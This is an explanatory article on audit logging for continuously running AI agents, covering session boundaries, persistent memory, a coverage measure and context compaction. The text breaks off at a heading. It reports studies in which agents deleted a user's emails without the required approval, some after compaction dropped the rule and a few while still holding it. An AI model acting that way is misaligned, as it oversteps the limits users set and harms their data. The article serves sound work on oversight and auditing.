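# Audit logging for AI systems that run continuously: what can be recorded and what is lost without session boundaries

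## What is a session, and why do audit logs rely on it?

An audit log is a record of events kept so that someone other than a system's operator can later establish what the system did and why. Companies that run AI systems usually organise this record by session, a stretch of interaction that they treat as one unit, with a recorded start and end. A session can be one conversation with a chatbot or one run of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs until it finishes a task.

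Sessions suit a system that starts fresh each time. But AI systems increasingly carry information from one run to the next, wake on a schedule, or take in continuous input, which makes it much less clear where a session would begin or end. Knowing what sessions provide helps show what an auditor loses in such cases.

A shop till illustrates the basic parts of audit logging. The till prints a line for every sale and refund. The paper roll is the log, and each line is a log entry. An audit takes place when a manager from another branch counts the cash in the drawer and checks it against the roll.

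The formal definitions are similar. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft logging standard put to a vote ending in February 2026, defines a log as an object that stores information on an AI system's events, and a log entry as the log's basic unit. An audit is a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, such as whether the cash in the till matches the roll. An entry can hold a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the content and a severity level. On the till roll, these might be 14:32, till 3, "refund", £12.50, and a flag because refunds over £10 need a supervisor.

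ISO/IEC's definition of an audit also includes internal audits, which an organisation conducts on itself. External auditors have a harder job because they did not witness the events and cannot fill gaps in the record from memory.

### The parts of an AI agent and its records

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and returns text. The code around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. A tool call is a request in the model's output for the harness to do something, such as search a mailbox or run a program. The harness carries out the request and passes the result back to the model as text.

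The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process in one call. In its developer documentation, OpenAI measures the window in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and counts the model's output against the same limit. The assembled context is the exact input the model receives in one call, including instructions, retrieved memories, summaries and tool results.

A transcript is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results of a run. It may differ from the context the model receives, because the harness can rearrange or drop material first. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long-running agents, makes this distinction under the heading "The session is not Claude's context window."

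Compaction replaces older context with a shorter version so that a run can continue beyond a single context window. Persistent memory is stored information that later runs can read, such as a file of notes that an agent writes on Monday and opens on Tuesday.

The terms "span" and "trace" come from ordinary software monitoring. A span is one timed operation, and a trace is the tree of spans belonging to one request or run. The monitoring project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for such data, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for a single model call. An agent that fixes a bug might leave one trace, with a span for the whole run and, beneath it, a span for every model call and tool call.

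Records of single calls, however many there are, form a record of a whole run only if something links them. In practice, the link is often a session identifier. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes logging of single calls from logging of whole runs by whether the calls are linked.

### What people mean by "session"

In networking, a session is a two-way link between devices that opens at one time and closes at another. Sessions in library search systems once had clear boundaries too, because people logged in for one task and then logged out. Jones and Klinkner (2008) point out in *Beyond the Session Timeout* that a log-in therefore marked out a single need for information, a series of successive queries and a short unbroken period of time. On the web, hardly anyone logs in and out for each task, so these three things no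 longer coincide, but people still use "session" for any of them.

Website operators settled on time as the way to decide when a session ends. According to Google's *[GA4] Session*, a help page for its web analytics product, a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity by default, and a site owner can extend that to 7 hours and 55 minutes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for session* treat a session as all the logs, events and spans that share one identifier. After a timeout, the software assigns a new identifier and may also record the previous one.

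AI companies have added their own meanings, which also conflict. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* describes a conversation as "(session, thread)", as if the three words meant the same thing. OpenAI lets developers keep using a stored conversation "across sessions, devices, or jobs", so the conversation outlasts the session. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal for signed records of AI coding work, defines a session as "one agent run or conversation" and produces one log for each. In Anthropic's hosted service, the session is the log itself, an append-only list of everything that happened.

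AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, gives each session identifier its own virtual machine, according to its *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. By default, the machine stops after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours in total, and the session can then resume on a new one. AWS sets the agent's code when it creates the machine, so a session that resumes after a software update would presumably run different code under the same identifier. An auditor who receives "the session log" therefore has to ask what "session" means in it.

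### How a timeout cuts up activity

Under an inactivity timeout, an event starts a new session if more than a set time has passed since the previous event, regardless of what either event contains.

Jones and Klinkner print a real example from 2007, in which one person made seventeen web searches over a night. Ten, between 23:43 and 00:46, were about hiking near San Francisco. The other seven, between 03:36 and 04:11, were about car repairs. Applying different timeouts to those timestamps gives different numbers of sessions:

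| Timeout | Sessions | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 | Hiking in four pieces, car repairs in three |
| 15 minutes | 5 | Hiking in three pieces, car repairs in two |
| 30 minutes | 2 | One session for hiking, one for car repairs |
| 3 hours | 1 | Hiking and car repairs together |

The usual 30-minute timeout happens to identify this person's sessions correctly, but it does worse on finer divisions. The searcher moved from one trail to a different park within three seconds, too quickly for any sensible timeout to separate the two searches, while the general search for hikes stopped and restarted over an hour.

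Annotators grouped the full sample of 8,226 queries from 312 people by what each person seemed to want. About 15% of these goals contained a pause of 30 minutes or more, so the standard timeout would split them. Jones and Klinkner also tested how well timeouts identified whether two successive queries belonged to the same goal. The 30-minute rule was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always answering "same goal" and 71.2% for the best threshold they could fit, just under five minutes. Adding other evidence, mainly the wording of the queries, raised accuracy to 93%. The annotators were guessing at strangers' intentions, and the study did not measure how well they agreed with one another, but the gap between 71.2% and 93% is large.

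Those percentages describe people using a search engine and will not carry over to AI agents, but session boundaries are arbitrary for agents too. Suppose a developer has an agent on AWS do a one-minute job every ten minutes, under one session identifier. Each call resets the idle timer, so the agent stays on one machine for eight hours. If the developer changes the interval to twenty minutes, the machine times out after every call, and the agent uses 24 machines over the same eight hours. A log organised by machine would show one long run in the first case and 24 short ones in the second, though the agent is doing the same job.

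### Five jobs of the session in an audit

Despite this looseness, auditors rely on the session for five purposes, which are easy to overlook when a system has sessions.

The most obvious reason audit logs rely on sessions is retrieval. An auditor starts from something that went wrong, such as faulty code, and has to find the relevant log entries. In Anthropic's hosted service, one request with a session's identifier returns its event log. In Kainan and Hershman's format, a signed statement about a code change points to the log of every captured session that affected it, together with a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the file) that exposes later edits. Kainan and Hershman present the format as a design and do not report it in operation.

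The auditor also has to know when the record is complete, which the end of a session is supposed to show. In practice, the end is less clearly marked than the start. OpenTelemetry requires software that tracks user sessions to emit an event at every start, but only recommends one at the end. Anthropic's *Session operations*, the manual for managing sessions in the hosted service, explains that a session becomes "idle" rather than "terminated" when it completes its work, and warns that an idle session may still have work open. When the entries stop, the job may therefore be finished or only paused.

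A session makes responsibility easier to assign because it is bounded, and usually one person or program started it with one set of permissions. Kainan and Hershman require the signed statement that covers a piece of work and its sessions to name an accountable owner by login or email. The statement can also name human reviewers.

A session also limits what information the model could have received before it acted. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, explains that each new session begins with a fresh context window, without the conversation history of earlier sessions. Someone investigating a mistake in Tuesday's session therefore doesn't need to read the transcript of Monday's, unless the agent carried notes forward, which Claude Code's memory feature allows.

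Finally, the session is the unit for counting, sampling and deleting. Calculating a fault rate requires a number of sessions to divide by, and a reviewer with time to read 200 records needs to know what counts as one record. Depending on the timeout, the night of hiking and car repairs is either seven sessions or one, so a single fault that night gives a fault rate of one in seven or one in one. Deleting a session from Anthropic's service permanently removes its events and its sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent ran code. OpenAI keep a stand-alone response for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to responses attached to a conversation, so the developer's choice of unit also determines how long the evidence is kept.

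### When a session record is enough

If a system resets between sessions, the session record arguably contains everything an auditor could want to know about the model's inputs, because of how developers call models. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's basic interface as stateless by default, which means the developer's program sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". The model keeps nothing from the previous turn, so it receives that turn again as text.

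Write $M$ for the model version and $S$ for the settings, which include the standing instructions, the list of available tools and any control over randomness. Let $h_t$ be the text of the session up to the $t$-th call. The output $y_t$ is then a random draw from a distribution that depends on these three things and nothing else:

$$y_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid M, S, h_t)$$

The text grows by the model's output and by whatever arrives next from outside, $u_{t+1}$, which is a user's message or a tool result:

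$$h_{t+1} = h_t + y_t + u_{t+1}$$

The session starts with only the first message, so $h_1 = u_1$. If the log holds that message and every later addition, it holds $h_t$ for every call, however long the session runs. A log of the model version, the settings and the text therefore contains everything that each output depended on. This is true even when outputs are partly random, because the log also contains the output that was produced.

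An auditor can use this to rule things out. Suppose a customer service chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer. The auditor reads the instructions and the few messages before the promise. If nothing there suggests a refund, the cause lies in the model itself or in the luck of the draw, and no other conversation can have contributed. (Why the model turned that input into that output is a separate question, which no amount of stored text answers.)

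The argument needs five premises:

1. The session starts clean. Nothing from earlier sessions reaches the model, apart from instructions that the recorded settings already contain.
2. Everything that reaches the model during the session enters the stored text.
3. The stored text matches the assembled context at each call, or an auditor can work out one from the other.
4. The record identifies the model version and the settings, and neither changes without an entry.
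5. The session ends, and the auditor then receives its log whole and unaltered.

The till works the same way. If the drawer opens with a known £100 and every movement of cash is printed on the roll, the £100 plus the printed movements equals the closing total. The figures won't match if yesterday's takings are still in the drawer, or if somebody takes out a note without printing a line.

Developers do rely on the argument. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a product article on the same hosted service, says that "a whole run can be reconstructed from its session at any point". The service uses this to recover from crashes by having a replacement harness fetch the log and continue from the last event. Recovery is less demanding than an audit, however, because a restarted agent needs only a context good enough to continue with, while an auditor needs the exact context the model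 had.

Even short conversations do not satisfy the premises automatically. Anthropic's message threads, a trial feature, keep the conversation on the company's servers, so each later request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Developers who log single requests used to capture the whole history in each one, but with threads they capture only a fragment and have to join the fragments to satisfy the third premise. A log can just as easily fail the fourth premise. Kainan and Hershman's session log format requires the name and version of the harness but makes the list of models optional, so a log can meet the format without identifying the model that produced the output.

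## How much of a persistent AI system's operation does a session record capture?

A session record contains everything a model received only if the session starts without state from earlier sessions and the log captures all later input. If a system keeps state between sessions, the record of its latest session can be complete and still lack most of the history behind an action.

### Running continuously and depending on stored state

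A persistent AI system's running time is a poor guide to what information an auditor will lack. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state that it accumulated before the current prompt or task. This definition includes an agent that wakes once a day and reads yesterday's notes, but excludes one that runs without a break and clears its state between requests.

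Ding and colleagues require an agent to have an identity that survives restarts, to own lasting state that it can change, and to be able to use that state in later actions. Notes that the agent writes but never reads back don't count, and neither does a fixed library it can search but not edit.

A program might ask a model to label every photograph from a factory camera, one request per photograph, all year. Each label depends only on the model, the settings and a single photograph, so a log of separate requests is enough to account for it. An assistant that runs for ten minutes every Monday and reads a file of notes is idle for more than 99% of the week, but it is much harder to audit.

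A little notation shows what changes. A clean session begins with only its first message, $h_1 = u_1$. The $k$-th session of a persistent agent begins with stored material as well:

$$h_1^{(k)} = m_k + u_1^{(k)}, \qquad m_k = g(m_{k-1},\, h^{(k-1)})$$

Here $m_k$ is what the harness loads from storage, $h^{(k-1)}$ is the full text of the previous session, and $g$ is the process that writes, merges and deletes memories. Many harnesses also fetch memories partway through a session, which the notation omits for simplicity. A log of session $k$'s assembled context still holds all of the model's input, but it doesn't record how $m_k$ was derived from $m_{k-1}$, $m_{k-1}$ from $m_{k-2}$, and so on back to the first session.

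### How operation outlasts a session

The simplest kind of stored state is memory, such as the notes that Claude Code can carry from one session into the next. OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, has skills, which are folders of written instructions it can load when a task calls for them. Ding and colleagues also count permissions, saved credentials and open commitments, which are less obvious. An access token that a user granted in March may let an agent open a file in June, with nothing in June's conversation to explain why it could.

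Agents also start work without anyone opening a session. Anthropic offers "routines" for Claude Code as a research preview. A routine is a saved prompt with a list of code repositories and connected services, and it runs on Anthropic's servers. It can start on a schedule (at most once an hour), when another program calls it, or when an event occurs on GitHub. Each run creates a new session and proceeds without asking anyone for approval. The code changes and messages it produces carry the account owner's name, even if the owner wasn't using the system at the time.

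The product's design determines how such runs map onto sessions. In Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, each pull request (a proposed change to shared code) gets one session, which also receives later comments and test failures. In the product documentation, each matching event instead starts its own session, so "two PR updates produce two independent sessions". A pull request that someone opens and then updates four times would leave one record under the announced rule and five under the documented one.

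Scheduled work can also run in one session or several. Anthropic's /loop command repeats a prompt inside one open session, while its cloud tasks run independently of any open session. An hourly check over an eight-hour day could therefore be one session or eight. The preview also caps GitHub events per hour, and the service drops any excess. A dropped event starts no session, so an auditor with every session record might still not know that the event happened.

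A single run can outgrow the context window. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang et al., 2026) names Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor as products that reportedly compact their context as it nears the limit. The session identifier stays the same, but late in the run the model's input no longer matches the transcript.

Delegation spreads one piece of work over several records. Anthropic's usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code can use subagents to do more work at once. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an experimental system in which each specialist agent has its own message history and context window and returns only its result to the main agent. The main agent's context then holds the request and the result, but the web pages that a research agent read in between are in a different record.

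Kainan and Hershman's session log format has an optional field that identifies the parent session when one run starts another. The field covers only delegation. If a session reads a note that another session wrote last month, the field does not link the two, because the earlier session did not start the later one.

Continuous audio and video are the hardest to divide into sessions, because input from a microphone or camera has no natural breaks. Home sensors pose a milder version of the problem. Home Assistant, open-source software for automating homes, stores sensor readings and events as they arrive. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes a prototype that connects Claude Code to Home Assistant and has the agent adjust smartphone reminders meant to improve sleep. Rezaee and Boccagno tested it on the first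 author's own data.

The agent ran eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026, and each time it reviewed the previous 30 days of data, so two runs a day apart shared 29 days. The first three runs found no clear pattern. On 16 August the agent found that days with fewer steps tended to go with shorter sleep, and it added a reminder to take an afternoon walk.

Every run left a good session record, a readable log of the dates and amount of data, the pattern the agent considered and the reason for its decision. But these logs describe the sensor data without reproducing it, so anyone checking whether the pattern was real also needs the database, which has no session boundaries.

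### Measuring what a record captures

Coverage is the fraction of what influenced an action that a given record lets an auditor recover. Write $I(a)$ for the set of inputs that influenced an action $a$, and $R$ for the record. Then

$$C_R(a) = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } I(a) \text{ that an auditor can recover from } R}{\text{number of inputs in } I(a)}$$

An auditor trying to recover an input may want its text (the words the model received) or its origin (where those words came from and who or what put them there). A record can capture one very well and the other badly.

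Take an invented case. A small firm has an assistant that pays suppliers. On day 60 of its operation, a schedule wakes it, and it pays £1,850 into a bank account. Eight inputs influenced the payment, and the firm logs the assembled context of every session:

| Input on day 60 | Where it came from | Origin in the day-60 log? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, version 14 | The firm's version history | Yes |
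| Email with an invoice for £1,850 | This session | Yes |
| Look-up showing the invoice is unpaid | This session | Yes |
| Scheduled prompt: "Pay invoices that are due" | A schedule that someone set on day 12 | No |
| Memory: the supplier's account now ends in 4471 | An email on day 23 | No |
| Memory: payments under £2,000 need no approval | A chat message on day 31 | No |
| Memory: pay invoices on the day they arrive | A chat message on day 8 | No |
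| Summary: supplier details are up to date | Several sessions between days 30 and 58 | No |

The log records the text of all eight inputs but the origin of only three, so text coverage is 100% and origin coverage is 37.5%.

Three weeks later, the supplier asks why it hasn't received its money. The auditor opens the log for day 60 and sees that the assistant used the account ending in 4471 because a memory contained that number. To find out whether the number came from the supplier or a fraudster, the auditor would have to examine the email from day 23, which is in another session's log, and the memory has no pointer to it.

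Text coverage would also fall if the firm kept only the messages and tool results, without the instructions, memories and summary that the harness added. The auditor would then have the text of three of the eight inputs and might not realise that a memory was involved.

The 37.5% figure treats all eight inputs as equally important, which they aren't. A fairer measure would weight each input by how much it affected the action. If the account number received all the weight, origin coverage for this payment would be zero. Finding the right weights is difficult because it requires working out what the assistant would have done without each input.

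The count also goes back only one step. The session on day 23 had its own inputs, including whatever led the assistant to believe the email, and some of those may also have been memories. Counting these earlier influences gives a larger denominator and usually a lower coverage figure, so auditors should report how far back they counted.

Coverage can fall as a system ages even if nobody changes the logging. If the log records the origin of three inputs but not of $n$ inputs carried over from earlier sessions, origin coverage is $3/(3+n)$. Coverage is 100% on the first day, when $n = 0$, 37.5% with five carried-over inputs, and 13% with twenty. It need not keep falling, because a harness can load only a limited amount of stored material. Brady's system, for example, limits the block of stored material at the start of each cycle to 8,000 characters by default, or about 2,000 tokens.

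### Is the captured share shrinking?

If agents come to rely more on memory, schedules and other agents, it is plausible that session records will capture a smaller share of what influences them. No one appears to have measured this share directly over time. Usage data on run length, stored instructions and unattended work provide only indirect evidence.

Run length has grown mainly among the heaviest users. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users used the product differently.

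The figures for Codex are larger. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up how long each user's agents were active per day. At OpenAI, which makes Codex, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April. Outside the company, the 99th percentile grew more slowly, by roughly 25% for users on organisational accounts and 50% for individuals.

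A total of 71 hours in a day is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock, but it could come from many short runs. A long run does not by itself reduce coverage. If a ten-hour session fits inside the context window and starts with no earlier context, its log can explain as much as the log of a ten-minute session. Longer runs affect coverage when they force compaction or draw on other records, and these totals don't distinguish those runs from the rest.

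Figures on task length are easy to mistake for running times. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November for the evaluation group METR that public models' abilities in areas relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR's widely cited "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic gives both numbers and warns against comparing them directly, since only the second is a running time.

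The tasks are also a poor test of persistence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that someone new to the project could do them, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. Self-contained tasks resemble the clean sessions for which session records work best. A rising time horizon therefore suggests that longer unattended runs are becoming possible, but it is not evidence that agents depend more on stored state.

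The same caution applies to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, which reports that over 70% of Codex users in May 2026 requested a task that would take a person more than an hour.

The closest available trend data on stored state covers the use of skills. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of active Codex users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% in the week ending 1 March 2026 to 26.6% in the week ending 11 June. Skills are only a rough proxy for memory, though. Some come preinstalled with the product, and organisations can keep skill files under version control, which would make their origin as easy to recover as that of the instructions in the day-60 case. There seems to be no comparable data on how often agents act on memories they wrote themselves.

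There is even less evidence on unattended runs, because the large usage studies mostly leave them out. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those in batch scripts, from their measure of running time. Anthropic's figures on turn length come from interactive sessions, as do the data in its later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. None of these numbers would change if a company moved half its work to overnight schedules.

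One part of Anthropic's study looked beyond interactive use, sampling 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API. The calls it rated most autonomous included regular "heartbeat" checks on system health and monitoring an inbox for urgent messages. About 73% of all the calls appeared to have some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so at least about a quarter of the calls had no human involved. There is no earlier figure to compare this with.

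Even with good data, average coverage depends on whether it is calculated per user or per action. Suppose 99 people each have an agent take one action with 90% coverage, while one heavy user's agents take 99 actions with 40% coverage. Average coverage is 89.5% per user but only 65% per action. Most people still use agents in a simple way. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before 11 June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. If heavy users do a growing share of the work, coverage per action could fall while the typical user's coverage stays the same.

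The share of a persistent AI system's operation that session records capture is probably falling for the most intensive users, but the evidence is too weak to establish a trend, and nobody has measured the size of the decline. Logging may also improve, which would counter it.

### Is a session only a label?

A good objection is that sessions don't cause any of this, because a session is a label on log entries and a company can keep one log across sessions. The email from day 23 and the payment from day 60 would then be in the same log, and the auditor would only have to look further back.

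Lin and colleagues built a system along these lines, called Scroll, which keeps everything that happens to an agent in one append-only log that spans sessions. Each event gets a permanent number, and the session identifier is just one of its fields, along with the time and the agent's identity. When the context grows too long, the harness removes older material from the model's view but leaves it in the log, where the model can write short programs to search for and retrieve it.

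This helps with origins as well as storage. In Scroll, the payment assistant would search the log and find the original email of day 23, under its own number, instead of needing a separate note about the bank account. If the assistant got all its history this way, origin coverage could rise from three of the eight inputs to seven, or to all eight if the log also recorded who set the schedule.

Lin and colleagues cleared the model's context at every session boundary and carried over only the log and a compact index to it. The agent then answered 94.8% of questions correctly on a benchmark with about 50 past sessions per question. On another, with histories of 10 million tokens, it scored 73.1%, which was 5.1 points above the best published memory system, though the comparison is loose because the other systems used different models. The questions covered the content of past conversations and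 did not test whether the agent or an outside auditor could establish why an earlier action took place. Still, the results suggest that a very long log without session boundaries remains searchable.

Sharif (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed standard log format submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Sharif lists the lack of session structure among the defects of current agent logs, arguing that without it nobody can reconstruct the full sequence of an agent's decisions. The draft expired on 29 September 2026 and has no standing as a standard.

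In Sharif's format, a session opens with a record of the agent's configuration and available tools, and should close with a record that contains a fingerprint of the whole session. Every record in between points to the previous one. If an agent splits into parallel paths, each path gets its own session identifier, and the parent session has to refer to it.

Anthropic's experience with its public API supports Sharif's basic point. The company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to study nearly a million tool calls individually, without seeing how they combined into longer sequences. Removing session boundaries doesn't help an auditor if the remaining calls aren't connected to each other.

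But a log of only well-formed sessions still has the gap that the day-60 case illustrates. Sharif requires the first record of each session to have no predecessor. The agent's identifier should survive restarts, so an auditor can collect its sessions and sort them by time, but the first record need not refer to the previous session. Sharif quotes the EU's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to allow logging "over the lifetime of the system", yet the chain of records restarts with every session.

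The format also stores digests of inputs instead of the inputs, to protect privacy. An auditor can use a digest to confirm that a given text is the one the agent received, but not to recover a text that nobody kept. The trail alone would therefore give a text coverage of zero for the payment on day 60.

The two designs conflict less than their starting points suggest. Lin and colleagues still put a session identifier on each event, and Sharif's records could in principle refer to the previous session. Whether the record connects an input to its source matters more than which design is used. Many agents keep short notes in a separate store. A log that spans their sessions would contain both the email of day 23 and the memory that came from it, but might not link them, in which case the auditor would have to match them by wording and date. Wang and colleagues apply a similar standard when they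 grade logging methods. To count as recording execution context, a method must capture changing state together with the identities or relations of the agents involved, so fixed identifiers alone are not enough.

A lifetime log also gives the auditor a lot to read. At about three quarters of a word per token, a history of 10 million tokens is about 7.5 million words, which would take 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Without sessions, the record has to be divided into some other, smaller unit. Brady's system, which runs as a continuous process, uses cycles, each consisting of one input, the model and tool calls that follow, and a response. Brady reports that an operator can trace any stored fact to the cycle that created it. The system produced 24,035 cycle log entries over 19 operating days, or about 1,265 a day, in one deployment with one operator.

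Another objection is that much of the missing history isn't worth recovering. Agents hold plenty of disposable state, such as an outdated plan or a wrong guess about someone's preferences, and overwriting it may take fewer resources than tracing it. Ding and colleagues accept this argument for short-lived state, but not for state that an agent keeps and acts on in ways that have consequences. The two can be hard to tell apart when the agent writes them, which makes the log difficult to design. On day 23, the new account number was just another line in a notes file, and it had no consequences until the assistant used it 37 days later.

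## What is lost when a long run shortens or hides its own context?

An agent can lose information within a session, not only between sessions. After compaction, the model continues from a summary, so the session's log may contain an instruction that the model no longer had when it acted.

### How compaction works

*Compaction*, a May 2026 version of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how this shortening works. The server counts the tokens in each request, and if the count exceeds a threshold (150,000 by default), the model writes a summary of the conversation so far. The server returns the summary in a special block, and the model continues from it. On later requests, the server discards all messages before the block, even if the developer's program still sends them.

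Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as a condition on length. Let $\ell(h_t)$ be the number of tokens in the session's text at call $t$, $L$ the size of the context window, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the window that may fill up first. Compaction starts when

$$\ell(h_t) \ge \alpha L$$

With a 200,000-token window and $\alpha = 0.9$, that happens at 180,000 tokens. If the harness compacts the context at call $s$, the model's input at a later call $t$ is no longer $h_t$ but

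$$x_t = C(h_s) + (\text{everything added since call } s)$$

where $C(h_s)$ is the summary. To work out what the model received, an auditor therefore needs the summary and the point at which it took over.

Under Anthropic's default instructions, the summary should contain anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The instructions don't mention rules the user set along the way. Developers can replace these instructions. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, from November 2026, they can also request a summary whenever they choose and keep the latest messages word for word.

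A long run can be compacted many times. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), two OpenAI models set to compact at 160,000 tokens did so 15 to 28 times per run on average. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a detail left out can return only if it is still recorded somewhere else, such as in a file. Larger context windows won't necessarily end compaction, because Anthropic also recommends it on the grounds that responses get worse as a conversation grows.

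### Three kinds of loss

In one of Wang and colleagues' test sessions, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The agent complied at first. The harness then compacted the context, and the summary left out the condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to carry on, it deleted ten emails.

An auditor could reach three different conclusions about those deletions, depending on what the operator kept:

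| What the log holds | What an auditor would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, plus the summary and the time it took over | The agent no longer had the instruction to wait |
| The summary and later messages only | Nobody told the agent to wait |
| The whole conversation, with no sign of compaction | The agent had the instruction and ignored it |

If the operator kept everything, only the model has lost information. The user's emails are still gone, but the auditor can find the cause by comparing the conversation with the summary.

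The log itself loses information when a developer deletes old messages after compaction. OpenAI's compaction guide suggests dropping items from before the latest compaction to keep requests small and fast. A program that stores only its current list of messages would then have no record of the user's condition.

An unmarked compaction is the most misleading case, because the log looks complete. Anthropic's server discards the old messages after the developer's program has sent them, so the developer's copy of the request still contains the instruction to wait. An auditor who overlooks the compaction block would blame the model for disobeying that instruction, and the operator might switch to another model while leaving the faulty summaries in place. The coverage measure doesn't detect this error because it counts inputs missing from the log, and here the log contains text that the model never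 received.

### Why a summary cannot identify the history behind it

It might seem that an auditor could work backwards from a summary to the conversation that produced it. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, explain why this fails. Because a summary leaves things out, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

$$C(h) = C(h'), \qquad h \ne h'$$

Suppose that in $h$ the user told the agent to wait for approval, and in $h'$ the user never did. Both could produce the summary "The user wants promotional emails removed. 40 reviewed, 10 suitable for deletion." Chai and colleagues argue that the model cannot tell from the summary alone whether the user gave that instruction. Nor can an auditor who has only the summary.

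Such collisions are unavoidable because there are far more possible long texts than short summaries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{750{,}000}$ possible texts of 150,000 tokens but only $10^{10{,}000}$ possible summaries of 2,000 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible long texts still far outnumber the sensible summaries.

A summary is still evidence, and its value depends on how reliably the summariser keeps such instructions. Let $q$ be the auditor's initial estimate of the probability that the user gave the rule, and $r$ the probability that a summary keeps a rule the user gave. If summaries never invent rules, then

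$$P(\text{rule given} \mid \text{summary omits it}) = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)}$$

The two main studies of compaction put $r$, the probability that a summary keeps a rule from the original context, at 17% and 81%. If an auditor starts with a 50% estimate that the context contained a rule, and the summary omits it, the estimate falls to 16% when $r$ is 81%. When $r$ is 17%, it falls only to 45%, so the omission is almost no evidence that the rule was absent.

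### How much do summaries lose?

The 17% figure comes from Wang and colleagues. They wrote 15 user rules and inserted each into the first user message of long conversations, most of about 100,000 tokens, covering ordinary chat, tool use and online research. Another model judged whether the compacted text still contained the rule. A method that keeps only the last five turns retained almost none of the rules, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Retention was higher in shorter contexts, reaching about 90% on the tool-use conversations at 10,000 tokens. Labelling a rule as important helped only a little.

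The inbox experiment tested what agents did as a result. Wang and colleagues ran it 100 times, using 20 random seeds and five wordings of the message that told the agent to continue. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of the sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair because the message to continue came only after compaction and may have encouraged some deletions.

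The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%). In the first two, the agent ignored an instruction it still had. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries still described deletion as the task.

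Salle and colleagues used more capable models and let them fill their own contexts. In one set of tests, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared once, at the start. On average, 0.92 of them were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the instructions for summarising included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

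If every compaction lost rules at the rate of the first, the tenth summary would have dropped about 2.9 of the three. The actual loss was slower, which may reflect large differences between models. Across all compactions, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the rise in dropped rules over time may also reflect the mix of runs, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later averages.

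The operator might not notice any of this from the agents' results. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raising the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens didn't measurably change task scores on two of the three benchmarks, and results on the third were too noisy to tell. Salle and colleagues argue that the agents could recover most of what they needed from their own files, but the rules weren't in those files.

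They also examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and another model judged whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, or 75.5% according to a judge from a different model family.

### Why 17% and 81% differ

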